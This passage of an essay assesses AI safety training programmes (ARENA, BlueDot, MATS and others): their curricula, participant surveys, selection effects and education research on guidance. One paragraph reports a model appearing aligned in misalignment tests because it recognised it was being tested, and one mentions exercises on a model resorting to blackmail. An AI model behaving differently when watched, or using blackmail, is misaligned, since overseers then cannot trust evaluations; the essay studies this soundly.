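Other objections are factual. Wentworth blamed the field's recruitment, which he thought relied mainly on university clubs full of fairly typical science undergraduates. According to a reply from the perspective of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of participants in the programme's last four or so rounds, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. In its latest round, student groups were the sixth-largest of the main sources of applicants, after personal recommendations, posts on X, AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The reviewer who voted against the post also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. These corrections weaken his case for recruiting different people but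 not his selection model, since a professional with a doctorate can follow Bob's path too.

A simple calculation shows why tractability matters and how a course could distort it. Suppose solving problem X would be worth 10 units and a newcomer has a 1 per cent chance of useful progress, while problem Y is worth 1 unit and the chance is 30 per cent. The expected values are

X: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1
Y: 1 × 0.30 = 0.3,

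so the newcomer should choose Y. But people who have just finished a week of exercises on Y may put their chance far too high, because somebody else made sure that every exercise had a solution. If the true chance is 0.5 per cent, Y is worth only 0.005 and X is the better choice. The exercises also give participants no information about the 10 and the 1. A newcomer can reasonably give weight to being good at a topic, provided the evidence comes from open-ended work and not just from completed exercises.

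### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

Sparse autoencoders are a good test because researchers learned within about two years that the technique was less useful for several purposes than they had hoped. Researchers were motivated to use it because they often found neurons, the individual units in a layer of a network, that responded to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of values across many neurons.

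A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It takes the values x from one layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and tries to rebuild the original values from the features:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W, V, b and c are numbers set by training, and each column of V is one feature's direction, kept at a fixed length. In the standard version, training makes this total as small as possible:

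‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The squared term is the error in reconstructing x. The other term penalizes nonzero features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the layer's values are (2, 0), the features (2, 0, 0) reconstruct them exactly. So do the features (3, 1, 1), since 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favors the features that use a single concept. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it.

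Training a sparse autoencoder makes an excellent exercise. The code is short, students can watch the loss (the total being minimised) fall, and some of the features are very easy to interpret. Sparse autoencoders weren't on the topic list for ARENA's second round in 2023. Interest in them grew after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* later that year. The paper gave early evidence that the technique worked, along with practical advice on training. By 2026 sparse autoencoders were part of ARENA's interpretability week.

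Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that in the first half of the year the team tried to improve some mediocre measures, such as how well the technique rebuilt a model's internal values in an interpretable form, and that he didn't learn much. The team then started asking what people could do with the technique. It was good at suggesting explanations when researchers had no idea why a model was behaving in a certain way, but simpler methods did better when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. These methods included linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of the model's internal values, and steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from those values to change what the model does. The team reported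 its negative results in 2025 and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Nanda contrasts this with a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in tests for misalignment, partly because it could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so they could test it properly again. The method was far simpler than a sparse autoencoder. Nanda now advocates "pragmatic interpretability". His team starts from something that would help make advanced AI safe and finds a task on current models that stands in for it. Members of his team may follow their curiosity at first, but after about two weeks they look for a concrete task that would show whether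 they have found anything true and useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* disputes that this solves the problem. It warns that such projects may lose to simpler methods on practical tasks, while the pressure to improve scores stops researchers from pursuing understanding for its own sake. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is closer to Nanda's position and argues that researchers should judge explanations by what they let people do as well as by how well they explain a model.

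Ordinary bootcamp practice probably wouldn't have warned a newcomer in 2024 about the limits of sparse autoencoders. Participants who train a sparse autoencoder see its loss fall and its features make sense, but specialists with the same kind of evidence learned little from it for half a year. It could have helped to have participants take a thousand labelled prompts, half of them harmful, train one classifier on the model's raw internal values and another on the autoencoder's features, and then test both on prompts from a new source. This exercise would take about an afternoon, but its writer would have had to think of the comparison before specialists made it a priority.

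Readers could have found a warning in the critique that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published in 2023, which the reading group later discussed. Segerie examined the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk and rejected most of them. Anyone who took the critique seriously would have asked what sparse autoencoders would let people do, the question that later led the DeepMind team to change course. But when Segerie reviewed the post more than a year later, he was more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he still saw big problems with them. A newcomer who followed his updated view would have become more optimistic at about the time Nanda's team was becoming less so.

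Participants in only one kind of course would not reliably have foreseen the problem. Reading could have suggested the right question, and a short experiment could have begun to answer it. The harm from getting it wrong was also moderate. Someone who spent 2024 on sparse autoencoders learned to work with a model's internal values, and could use that skill on probes and steering vectors the following year.

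### What survey courses leave out

Survey courses also influence their participants' choices, mainly through what they leave off the reading list. In 2024 BlueDot Impact tried a new session on robustness, unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and AI control. Jones reported that BlueDot was considering dropping control because participants or staff saw it as the least relevant of these topics, later sessions didn't build on it, few good resources existed, and people could easily pick it up later. By late 2026 BlueDot listed control as a key technique in its Technical AI Safety course, alongside interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight.

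Each reason made sense for planning a course, but only relevance related to the value of the research. A shortage of good readings is a particularly poor guide to that value, because new topics usually have few. If courses leave those topics out, fewer newcomers learn about them and fewer people write introductions, so the shortage lasts longer. BlueDot also treated higher ratings for its readings as a sign of improvement, as long as participants still met the learning objectives. That is a sensible way to improve the readings on a given topic, but it could push organisers towards topics that already have good introductions.

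Interpretability also did well by this measure here. According to Jones, its session had the highest-rated resources in 2024, but it also drew the most complaints at the end of the course because several participants found the readings too hard. Several people suggested spreading the topic over two sessions, which would have made it easier to follow but also given it twice as much time as the topics next to it.

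One facilitator made a more basic criticism, suggesting that the course's techniques didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones agreed with a related complaint, that the course might not be clear enough about catastrophic risks, and planned changes to the introductory session. Under Wentworth's post, a commenter who had built an alternative course complained that BlueDot had removed its module on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and make decisions. The commenter thought BlueDot's course mainly prepared people for experimental work at AI companies. This is a rival's view, but if it is right, the omission matters because participants can't compare agent foundations with other agendas without knowing it exists.

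AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's course under its earlier name, ranked third among the sources of MATS applicants, so if its organisers drop a topic, many future researchers may start without having heard of it. Such selection is harder to notice in a reading list that seems to cover the whole field than in a bootcamp, where participants can see that they are spending a week on interpretability and can guess that the week reflects what is easy to teach.

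Organisers can make up for some of this by assigning criticism of the topics they do include. MAIA's reading group at MIT asks participants to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. It lists Segerie's critique as recommended rather than core reading, so busy participants may skip it.

### How ARENA has broadened its material

After the second round, O'Rourke and McDougall decided to make the course more balanced. They planned to add methods that change a model's behaviour through its internal values, and to give more time to adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and scalable oversight. They also hoped to write material on attacks against models and on evaluations, but in the third round these topics would appear only as options for replicating a paper. They wanted to work with experts on these topics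 first, and worried that good teaching material on any of them might also help people make AI more capable.

Even these plans favoured topics that suited coding exercises. O'Rourke and McDougall thought evaluations would fit a bootcamp well because much of the work is writing code around a language model and designing prompts. They looked for scalable oversight papers that would suit a workshop or exercises. Research that produces theorems or conceptual arguments is much harder to fit into a course like this, however important it may be.

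Later additions follow the same pattern. *New ARENA material* introduced eight sets of exercises, most of them for the alignment science chapter. In one set, participants repeat published work on which sentences in a model's written reasoning matter most to its answer, then extend it to a scenario in which a model resorts to blackmail. In another, they find and adjust directions inside a model that correspond to its personality. In a third, they build a small version of Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to investigate another for bad behaviour. The curriculum now covers a much wider range of problems than in 2023, including some that have little to do with circuits.

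ARENA also added material on AI control before its eighth round in 2026. Participants liked it and asked for more, along with exercises on scalable oversight, debate and attacks on models. One participant asked whether the course should put less weight on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's shifting priorities. That concern is reasonable for a job seeker, but employers' priorities, like the availability of exercises, can be a poor guide to what makes AI safer.

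Participants' ratings gave ARENA little reason to cut the interpretability week. Nine of the 26 chose it as their favourite part of the curriculum, more than chose any other week, and only one chose evaluations. Participants also found the evaluations exercises less polished, so they may have been rating the teaching more than the research. Organisers who gave more time to the favourite week would be repeating the process that O'Rourke and McDougall described in 2023.

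## What the programmes' own results show

Most published results for these courses come from surveys of participants and counts of how many later work in AI safety. Organisers and funders have good reasons to collect both, but someone can become a better programmer, enjoy the course and find a job without getting better at telling promising research from unpromising research.

### ARENA's goal of improving participants' views

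To meet ARENA's 2023 goal of informing participants' own views of research agendas, staff planned reading groups and talks. They also expected participants to try out ideas in their capstones and hoped they would learn from one another's opinions over the six weeks. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that the reading groups and talks were less organised than they would have liked. At the end of the programme they asked participants how their views had changed, but found it hard to judge success because "there isn't really a 'correct' belief here".

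Many participants became more interested in governance work. This surprised O'Rourke and McDougall, who had mainly aimed to train technical researchers. The survey couldn't show whether participants had weighed technical work against governance and chosen well, or had simply disliked the coding. ARENA could still have tested something narrower than whether participants' beliefs were correct, such as whether they could give the best objection to the agenda they preferred.

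The same survey asked whether the capstone had given participants a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them better for it. Twelve of the 15 who answered agreed, and three were neutral. This question is closer to tactical judgment, but it measures how prepared people felt. O'Rourke and McDougall also wanted to score each capstone on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clear and replicable reporting, and engineering. Those scores would have been better evidence of research skill than participants' opinions, though none of the five criteria covers whether the research question was worth asking.

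By autumn 2025, ARENA had dropped the goal of improving participants' views. Its reports on the sixth, seventh and eighth rounds rely on surveys and include no capstone scores.

### Three rounds of self-ratings

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and on the last. In both surveys, they rate their skill in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), and in the last they also name the most valuable thing they gained. Staff sort those answers into themes they choose themselves, and one answer can count towards several themes.

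| | Sixth round (autumn 2025) | Seventh round (early 2026) | Eighth round (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations, before and after | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
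| Most valuable gain: machine-learning skills | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| Most valuable gain: connections | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Most valuable gain: confidence | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Most valuable gain: career prospects or a good capstone | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Average ratings rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points in every subject in every round. Participants almost certainly learned a good deal. In the eighth round, their ratings rose even more for specific tasks they had just done, such as building a PPO agent (from 2.9 to 7.6).

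Differences between rounds are harder to interpret. ARENA took the seventh group's high self-ratings as a sign of an unusually strong intake. The eighth group faced more competition for places and included more doctoral students, yet its members rated themselves lower at the start. ARENA suggested that doctoral students from outside AI safety were especially aware of the gaps in their knowledge. That explanation is plausible, but if stronger participants can rate themselves lower, a half-point difference between two rounds is poor evidence of a difference in skill.

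The starting ratings can also be inaccurate. Some participants in the sixth round told ARENA that they had known too little at the start to see how much they were missing. If someone gives themselves a 4, later realises they were really a 2, and finishes at 6, they have gained four points, but the survey records two. ARENA then began asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh round, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and two said too high. Because the errors went in both directions, ARENA can't correct for them by adding a fixed amount.

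Even an accurate self-rating may not measure judgment. In the eighth round, average confidence in designing evaluations rose from 5.0 to 8.1, while some participants still asked for guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak. This was the largest gain among the round's three subjects, although participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, their shortest estimate for any week of the course.

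The list of most valuable gains has no heading for judging research. Staff drew the headings from what people wrote, so few participants can have named judgment as their main gain. They may still have improved at it, since they were asked only for the most valuable thing. The participant in the eighth round valued learning what people in the field consider important. That is close to strategic judgment, or at least to the knowledge it depends on, but staff could only have counted the answer under skills, connections, confidence or careers.

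Six participants in ARENA's eighth round finished with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications came directly from attending ARENA. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. ARENA sees these changes as participants finding out whether the work suits them. That helps them choose a career, but a person can discover that they like interpretability without learning whether it is worth doing.

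### Who hired MLAB's participants

Employers' decisions are stronger evidence than self-ratings because employers bear the consequences of a bad hire. After the first MLAB in January 2022, Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job outside alignment. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start a job right away. If all four offers went to the remaining nine or so, almost half of the participants who were available received one.

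Redwood had chosen the bootcamp's participants from many more applicants than it had places for, then watched them program for several weeks. It may have used the bootcamp mainly to find and hire people who were already good. It was also hiring for its own kind of work, and Shlegeris had designed the course around the skills he thought that work required. A job offer from Redwood is therefore good evidence that someone could do machine-learning research there, but much weaker evidence that they could judge whether Redwood's agenda was good.

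Someone from ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, later said similarly that Redwood's training and recruitment efforts had been their biggest single source of hires, with three employees and two people on trial at the time. They had taken MLAB and called it the best learning experience they had ever had by a fairly wide margin. But they said they were socially close to Redwood, and their count included people from another Redwood programme and people who had only applied to Redwood or worked there. Another MLAB participant was impressed by its quality but thought they would have gained much more from it a year or two earlier.

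### BlueDot's review of research taste

BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course is the only one of these programmes whose staff reported on research taste directly. Jones defined it as "being able to distinguish between good and bad research ideas", which is close to research judgment as a whole. Staff assessed it mainly from participants' final projects. Jones thought the course had done better than earlier rounds, but that most people had only gone from "poor" to "okay".

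This is useful evidence because someone other than the participant made the assessment, and because Jones had little reason to report such a modest result unless he believed it. It is still an impression rather than a measurement, because participants submitted projects only at the end and staff had no comparable earlier project to show that someone had started out "poor". Jones also thought that a new proposal template had helped quite a lot. A template that prompts participants to state what their project will be compared with can improve the proposal immediately, but they may forget to consider this next time.

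The project figures improved from one round to the next.

| | Submitted a project | Submissions rated high-quality | All participants with a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the other two, for example 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28. Between the rounds, BlueDot kept people in the same groups for the project phase, set weekly goals, provided templates and showed participants examples of the best earlier projects. It also changed how it recruited judges, advertising the job and testing applicants instead of relying on staff, facilitators and people they knew. The new judges may have been more generous or more demanding, so the rise from 42 to 56 per cent can't be put down to better projects alone. The judges also saw nothing from the half of participants who didn't submit, who may have had worse ideas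 or just less free time.

BlueDot wanted its graduates to have more impact on important problems, but Jones acknowledged that it tracked attendance, ratings and projects instead because impact takes a long time to show. Staff thought participants had done best on knowledge, while critical thinking and research taste lagged behind. One would expect a survey course to produce this pattern if reading gives people the facts needed for strategic judgment faster than it develops that judgment.

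### What happened to BlueDot's 2022 participants

The most impressive career figures come from the 2022 round, which the team ran before it became BlueDot. The team accepted 342 of 450 applicants and judged that 18 of those accepted, or 5 per cent, were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 staff looked up everyone's online profiles and publications and sent a survey. They found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time, which they reported as 37 per cent, though 123 of 342 is closer to 36 per cent.

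The increase of 105 people overstates how many changed career because of the course. According to the organisers, 85 of them already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied, and the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20, about 6 per cent of those accepted, had expressed no such interest, and the organisers thought most of them would otherwise be doing something else. Even that estimate depends on what participants said two years later about their own decisions, and by then the field was hiring far more people.

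In 2022 the organisers also didn't reliably know who attended each session or did the reading, so they couldn't check whether people who took the whole course were more likely to enter the field than people who dropped out after the first week. If both groups had been equally likely to enter it, the course would probably have deserved little of the credit.

A newer figure is lower but uses a different definition. BlueDot Impact says that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. This figure counts graduates rather than everyone accepted, covers several courses, and allows six months instead of the earlier study's roughly two years. BlueDot Impact also looks for promising participants during its Technical AI Safety course, introduces them to people who are hiring and gives some of them grants. A participant could therefore get a job through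 an introduction without having learned to judge research any better.

### Smaller and mixed programmes

Some programmes use a bootcamp's material without requiring people to leave their jobs, and others combine coding with reading. These programmes separate a few of the differences between ARENA and BlueDot.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught parts of ARENA's curriculum in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays in 2025. Except during the project phase, participants also studied for almost three and a half hours a week, so the course took roughly 140 hours. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each week they rated how well they could explain the main ideas to a newcomer, and most were moderately to very confident. This measure is slightly better than a general skill rating because it refers to a definite task, but nobody checked the explanations.

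TARA's participants estimated on average that they had a 42 per cent chance of finishing the curriculum alone. One ARENA participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. If so, part of the apparent effect of the teaching method comes from turning up every week, which a well-run reading group can also provide. By the time of TARA's report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects.

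The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp mixed the two approaches more deliberately. Participants worked through ARENA's material remotely for five weeks, then spent a week on projects together in Finland. After each chapter they read two short texts on strategic questions and discussed them in groups. According to Tutke, the Finnish Center for Safe AI, participants liked the readings very much but had more mixed opinions of the discussions, which had no facilitators. In the project week the organisers added an hour of discussion about alignment research in general because one participant wanted more of it. Roughly half of the 12 participants were active in AI safety a few months later. The organisers reported that every self-rating had gone up, but they didn't test whether the strategic readings had changed anyone's choice of project.

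ML Safety Scholars, which the Center for AI Safety ran in summer 2022, had the most conventional academic assessment. Its mostly undergraduate students spent ten weeks on lectures, programming assignments and readings. They also had to summarise research papers and give a serious strength and weakness of each. Few other exercises in these programmes required students to judge research directly. Woodside, who managed the programme, reported that students overwhelmingly liked the paper readings and mostly did well in a final exam.

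Woodside also tested whether students' backgrounds predicted their grades, and found no significant effect from either an earlier online machine-learning course or a reading group such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. This is the closest thing to a comparison of the two routes using one set of grades, but the evidence is weak. Only 63 students graduated, about 18 of whom had been in a reading group, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also excluded the 41 students who dropped out, and the grades covered the whole course, which was mostly ordinary machine learning.

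Less selective courses lose many more people. AI Safety Collab, which runs discussion courses, accepted nearly all of its 118 applicants in winter 2023. Fifty-five never attended, 30 completed the course and fewer than five submitted a project. About 18 people gave feedback. If staff had judged research taste from projects, as BlueDot did, they would have assessed only a handful of the most determined people in the group.

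### How selection could explain the careers

Four of the programmes published both how many people they accepted and what happened to them afterwards.

| Programme | Accepted | Career result | When and how staff found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, eighth round | 30 of 571 (5%) | 6 of 26 had full-time jobs lined up, all agreed beforehand | Survey on the last day |
| Finnish bootcamp | 13 of about 80 (16%) | About half of 12 active in AI safety, some part-time | Organisers' account a few months later |
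| TARA | 21 of 46 (46%) | 4 of 19 had a research place or part-time role | Organisers' report after the course |
| BlueDot, 2022 | 342 of 450 (76%) | 37% working more or less full-time | Online search and survey about two years later |

(ARENA also gives the number it selected as 35, which would make its acceptance rate 6 per cent.)

The last column alone rules out a simple ranking, because people had anywhere from no time to two years to find work. The comparison would be unfair even if every programme had waited two years and counted the same kinds of job.

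Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bootcamp and another 1,000 to a survey course, and that neither course has any effect on careers. In each group, 300 applicants are well prepared and have a 60 per cent chance of working in AI safety two years later whether or not they take a course. The other 700 have a 20 per cent chance. The bootcamp accepts 160 people, 120 of them well prepared. The survey course accepts 760, including 280 who are well prepared. The shares who end up in AI safety are

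bootcamp: (120 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2) / 160 = 80 / 160 = 50%
survey course: (280 × 0.6 + 480 × 0.2) / 760 = 264 / 760 ≈ 35%.

The imaginary courses have the same acceptance rates as the Finnish bootcamp and BlueDot's 2022 course, and their results are close to the real ones, even though neither imaginary course has any effect. Selection can also hide a real benefit. If the survey course raised everyone's chances by ten percentage points, its share would rise to about 45 per cent, but it would still look worse than the bootcamp, which has no effect.

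The programmes select applicants for much the same qualities that their career figures later measure. ARENA's two main criteria are technical ability and how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety. The Finnish organisers looked for people who could contribute to the field soon after the course, and asked in interviews how candidates formed their views on different approaches to safety. The organisers may have chosen people who already had good strategic judgment. The courses may still have had an effect, but a high success rate afterwards can't establish that.

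The programmes also differ in how much time they take. If bootcamp graduates improved twice as much in 200 hours as survey participants did in 30, they would have improved less per hour, and a fair comparison would be with 200 hours of reading and discussion. People who can take five weeks off also differ from people who can only spare evenings, in ways that affect what they do after the programme.

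Many people take both kinds of course. MATS announced that it expected new fellows in its eighth round either to know the field as well as someone who had completed the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course or to take that course before training began. ML4Good (2026), which runs short bootcamps, looks for applicants who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. Of ML Safety Scholars' graduates, 29 per cent had been in a reading group. Someone who takes a survey course, then a bootcamp, then a fellowship and gets a job can be counted as a success by all three programmes.

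### A test of research taste

A common test would let programmes compare graduates without waiting to see how their careers turn out, and at least one organisation has tried to build one. In 2026 MATS asked applicants for empirical research to evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compared the scores of 393 applicants with whether any mentor had shortlisted them.

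The test predicted mentors' choices modestly. A applicant whom a mentor had ranked scored higher than one whom no mentor had ranked about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of the applicants who scored in the top band and 12 per cent of those who scored in the bottom band. A combined score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills, based on applicants' written materials, predicted mentors' choices about equally well for the same applicants.

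Applicants with better technical and research records apparently did no better at evaluating an unfamiliar research direction. The correlation between the two scores was 0.03. This bears on whether technical skill carries over to judging research, but the applicants had already passed two rounds of selection, and a relationship that exists among all newcomers can disappear within a group selected for ability. The test may also be noisy.

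A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better judgment either. Mentors seem to have known how applicants did on the test, so the scores may have influenced the rankings they were supposed to predict. Mentors can also share a mistaken view of what good research looks like. And 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top band's 64.4. Courses that wanted to use such a test would have to supervise it, or the scores would partly measure the participants' AI models.

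MATS had a second measure related to strategic judgment. It asked applicants to rank AI risks by importance and scored how closely they matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. A survey course would probably raise an applicant's score, as would a few weeks of informal conversation with safety researchers. But the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference ranking, so a newcomer with good reasons to disagree would do badly.

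The same analysis could have compared applicants who had taken different courses, but a fault in the application form swapped two panels. People who said they had taken a course were asked for details of a research programme, and vice versa, so MATS could trust the details only for applicants who had ticked both boxes. The fault did not affect the count of how many kinds of AI safety activity each person had taken part in, but that count barely predicted which applicants were ranked. Ranked applicants had the higher count only about 52 per cent of the time.

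MATS (2026) found that in three earlier rounds, a standard coding test predicted which applicants got in but not how mentors later rated them. Good coders may therefore raise a bootcamp's fellowship placement rate without being better researchers than its other participants. But mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom could code well, so the test may still identify applicants who would struggle.

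Even the mentors' ratings don't measure judgment separately. Mentors scored fellows on subject skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything known from the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round. Much of the rest may come from the project and how well the fellow and mentor get on, neither of which an earlier course controls.

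A proper comparison would take applicants who were willing to attend either kind of course, assign them at random, give both groups the same number of hours, and have them judge the same research proposals before and after. ARENA's size makes this difficult. With 26 people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about

2.8 × √(2 / 26) ≈ 0.78

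standard deviations, slightly more than the effect that Shen and Tamkin found for AI assistance with the same number of people. With the 342 people BlueDot accepted in 2022, split into two groups of 171, the figure would be about 0.30. The organisers of large survey courses are therefore in a much better position to run such a trial than the organisers of bootcamps, and could start by randomly giving half of their groups a week of experiments in place of a week of reading.

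## What education research says about practice and instruction

Education researchers have run controlled comparisons, which the alignment programmes lack. Most participants were school or university students learning subjects with settled answers, such as algebra and introductory physics.

### The dispute over guidance

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argued against the idea that beginners learn a subject best by working the way experts do. They criticised any course in which students have to discover essential information for themselves. They included problem-based learning, where medical students might diagnose a patient, and inquiry learning, where pupils investigate a scientific question, in this criticism. The three concluded that half a century of experiments favours showing beginners explicitly what to do and how to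 do it.

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argued that supporters of minimally guided teaching confuse practising a discipline with learning it. Scientists draw on a large store of knowledge when they investigate a question, and students don't acquire that knowledge by imitating how scientists work. They cited a review of medical schools in which students on problem-based courses scored lower in basic science and got better marks for clinical work, but also ordered more unnecessary tests. If they are right, having newcomers do research is a poor way to teach them research.

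Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, agreed that there was little evidence for unguided learning but denied that problem-based and inquiry courses were unguided. Teachers on these courses ask leading questions, hand out templates, demonstrate how an expert would reason, and give short lectures once students see why they need them.

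The largest example Hmelo-Silver and colleagues gave came from a city school district in the American Midwest, where 1,803 pupils took inquiry-based science units and 17,562 pupils at other schools did not. On the state's standardised tests, the inquiry pupils scored 0.44 standard deviations higher in the first year group and 0.37 higher in the second. The smaller effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The schools may have differed in other ways, and Hmelo-Silver and colleagues accepted that there were few controlled experiments on such courses. In a better controlled study they cited, business students learned one concept through a problem and another through a lecture, in random order. The students remembered the facts equally well, but wrote more integrated explanations of the concept they had learned through a problem.

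Schmidt, Loyens and colleagues (2007), in *Problem-based learning is compatible with human cognitive architecture*, also accepted that novices need guidance, but argued that problem-based learning provides it. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) replied that their critics' position led to "a series of logical contradictions". By then, everyone in the dispute agreed that beginners need a lot of help, and they were arguing about what kind to give and when.

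The 2006 critique therefore applies only partly to bootcamps. ARENA's short exercises come with hints and model solutions, which makes them much closer to what Kirschner and colleagues recommend than to discovery learning. The critique applies better to replicating a whole paper, which Shlegeris had rejected for beginners on similar grounds. It also applies to the capstone and to the evaluations exercises for which participants wanted clearer guidance.

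### Why worked examples help beginners

Kirschner and colleagues based their case on the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about. People can hold four to seven new items at once, and perhaps only two or three if they have to do something with them. Without rehearsal, they lose almost everything new within 30 seconds. These limits don't apply to material a person already knows well. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and reproduce it far better than novices, but they do no better when the pieces are placed at random.

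Someone writing activation patching for the first time has to remember six new things: which run supplies the stored values, which run to overwrite, the layer, the head, the position in the text, and which direction of change counts as recovery. A researcher who has done it many times can treat "patch this head" as a single step and use the rest of their attention to ask whether the result makes sense.

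A worked example is a problem with a full step-by-step solution. In experiments from the 1980s, algebra students who studied worked examples learned more than students who solved the same problems themselves, and later researchers found the same effect in many other subjects and kinds of learner. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution takes up the working memory a beginner needs to notice why the solution works, so a beginner can solve problems for a long time and learn almost nothing.

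The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain experience and eventually reverses. Someone who already knows a method learns little from reading an explanation of it and more from solving the problem. The advantage also disappears if the example is so badly laid out that following it is as demanding as finding the answer. In another experiment that Kirschner and colleagues describe, novices learned less from free exploration than from worked examples, while people who knew more did equally well with either.

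Bootcamp groups include both beginners and more experienced learners. A doctoral student in machine learning and a career changer may work on the same exercise, and the amount of help that suits one will be wrong for the other. Optional hints partly solve this if learners can judge well when they need one.

Worked examples help people who read them to find out why each step follows from the last. In the trial of AI coding help, participants who let the assistant write everything had a complete solution in front of them but did badly on the quiz. This doesn't contradict the research on worked examples, because those participants were under time pressure to finish a program and had little reason to study how it worked.

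### Trying a problem before hearing the explanation

A good deal of evidence suggests that teachers should set problems before explaining, although the working-memory argument suggests the reverse order. In one experiment that Hmelo-Silver and colleagues cite, students who first tried to explain the results of real memory experiments learned much more from a later lecture on memory than students who hadn't.

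In a 2021 meta-analysis, two researchers pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. In each comparison, one group tried a problem before receiving instruction and the other received instruction first. Trying the problem first improved conceptual understanding and the ability to apply it to new cases by 0.36 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The order made no detectable difference to how well learners carried out procedures (−0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.15).

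Most students fail at the first problem, which they try before the teacher explains the material. In the version of this method called "productive failure", the teacher intends them to fail. While trying, students recall what they already know and find where it falls short, so they listen to the explanation with a question they want answered. The benefit was larger when the teacher built the explanation on the students' attempts and when students worked in groups.

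The benefit of trying problems before instruction disappeared or reversed in some conditions. Children in roughly the second to fifth years of school did slightly better with instruction first, probably because they knew too little to make a useful attempt. Instruction first also had a small advantage for general skills, such as designing an experiment that changes one variable at a time. Some later work suggests that the benefit of trying first shrinks when the material has many parts that depend on one another, as one would expect from the working-memory argument.

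There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the average. In about half of the comparisons, students weren't randomly assigned, and nearly three quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics or physics. One of the two researchers had developed productive failure, and they found most of their studies by searching for papers that cited its founding articles. They also estimated an effect of 0.87 after adjusting for publication bias, but they used only statistically significant results to calculate it, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

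Bootcamps mostly explain material before participants try problems. These results suggest that this order does no harm when participants are learning a procedure, such as how to store a head's output, but it may make them learn ideas less well. Before the patching lecture, an instructor could tell participants that they may copy any number from one run of the model into another, and give them fifteen minutes to work out how to find the heads that matter. Many would propose deleting heads one at a time. The instructor could then explain why that fails when two heads do the same job, and participants would be more likely to remember the explanation because their own idea had failed.

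### Laboratory courses that confirm known results

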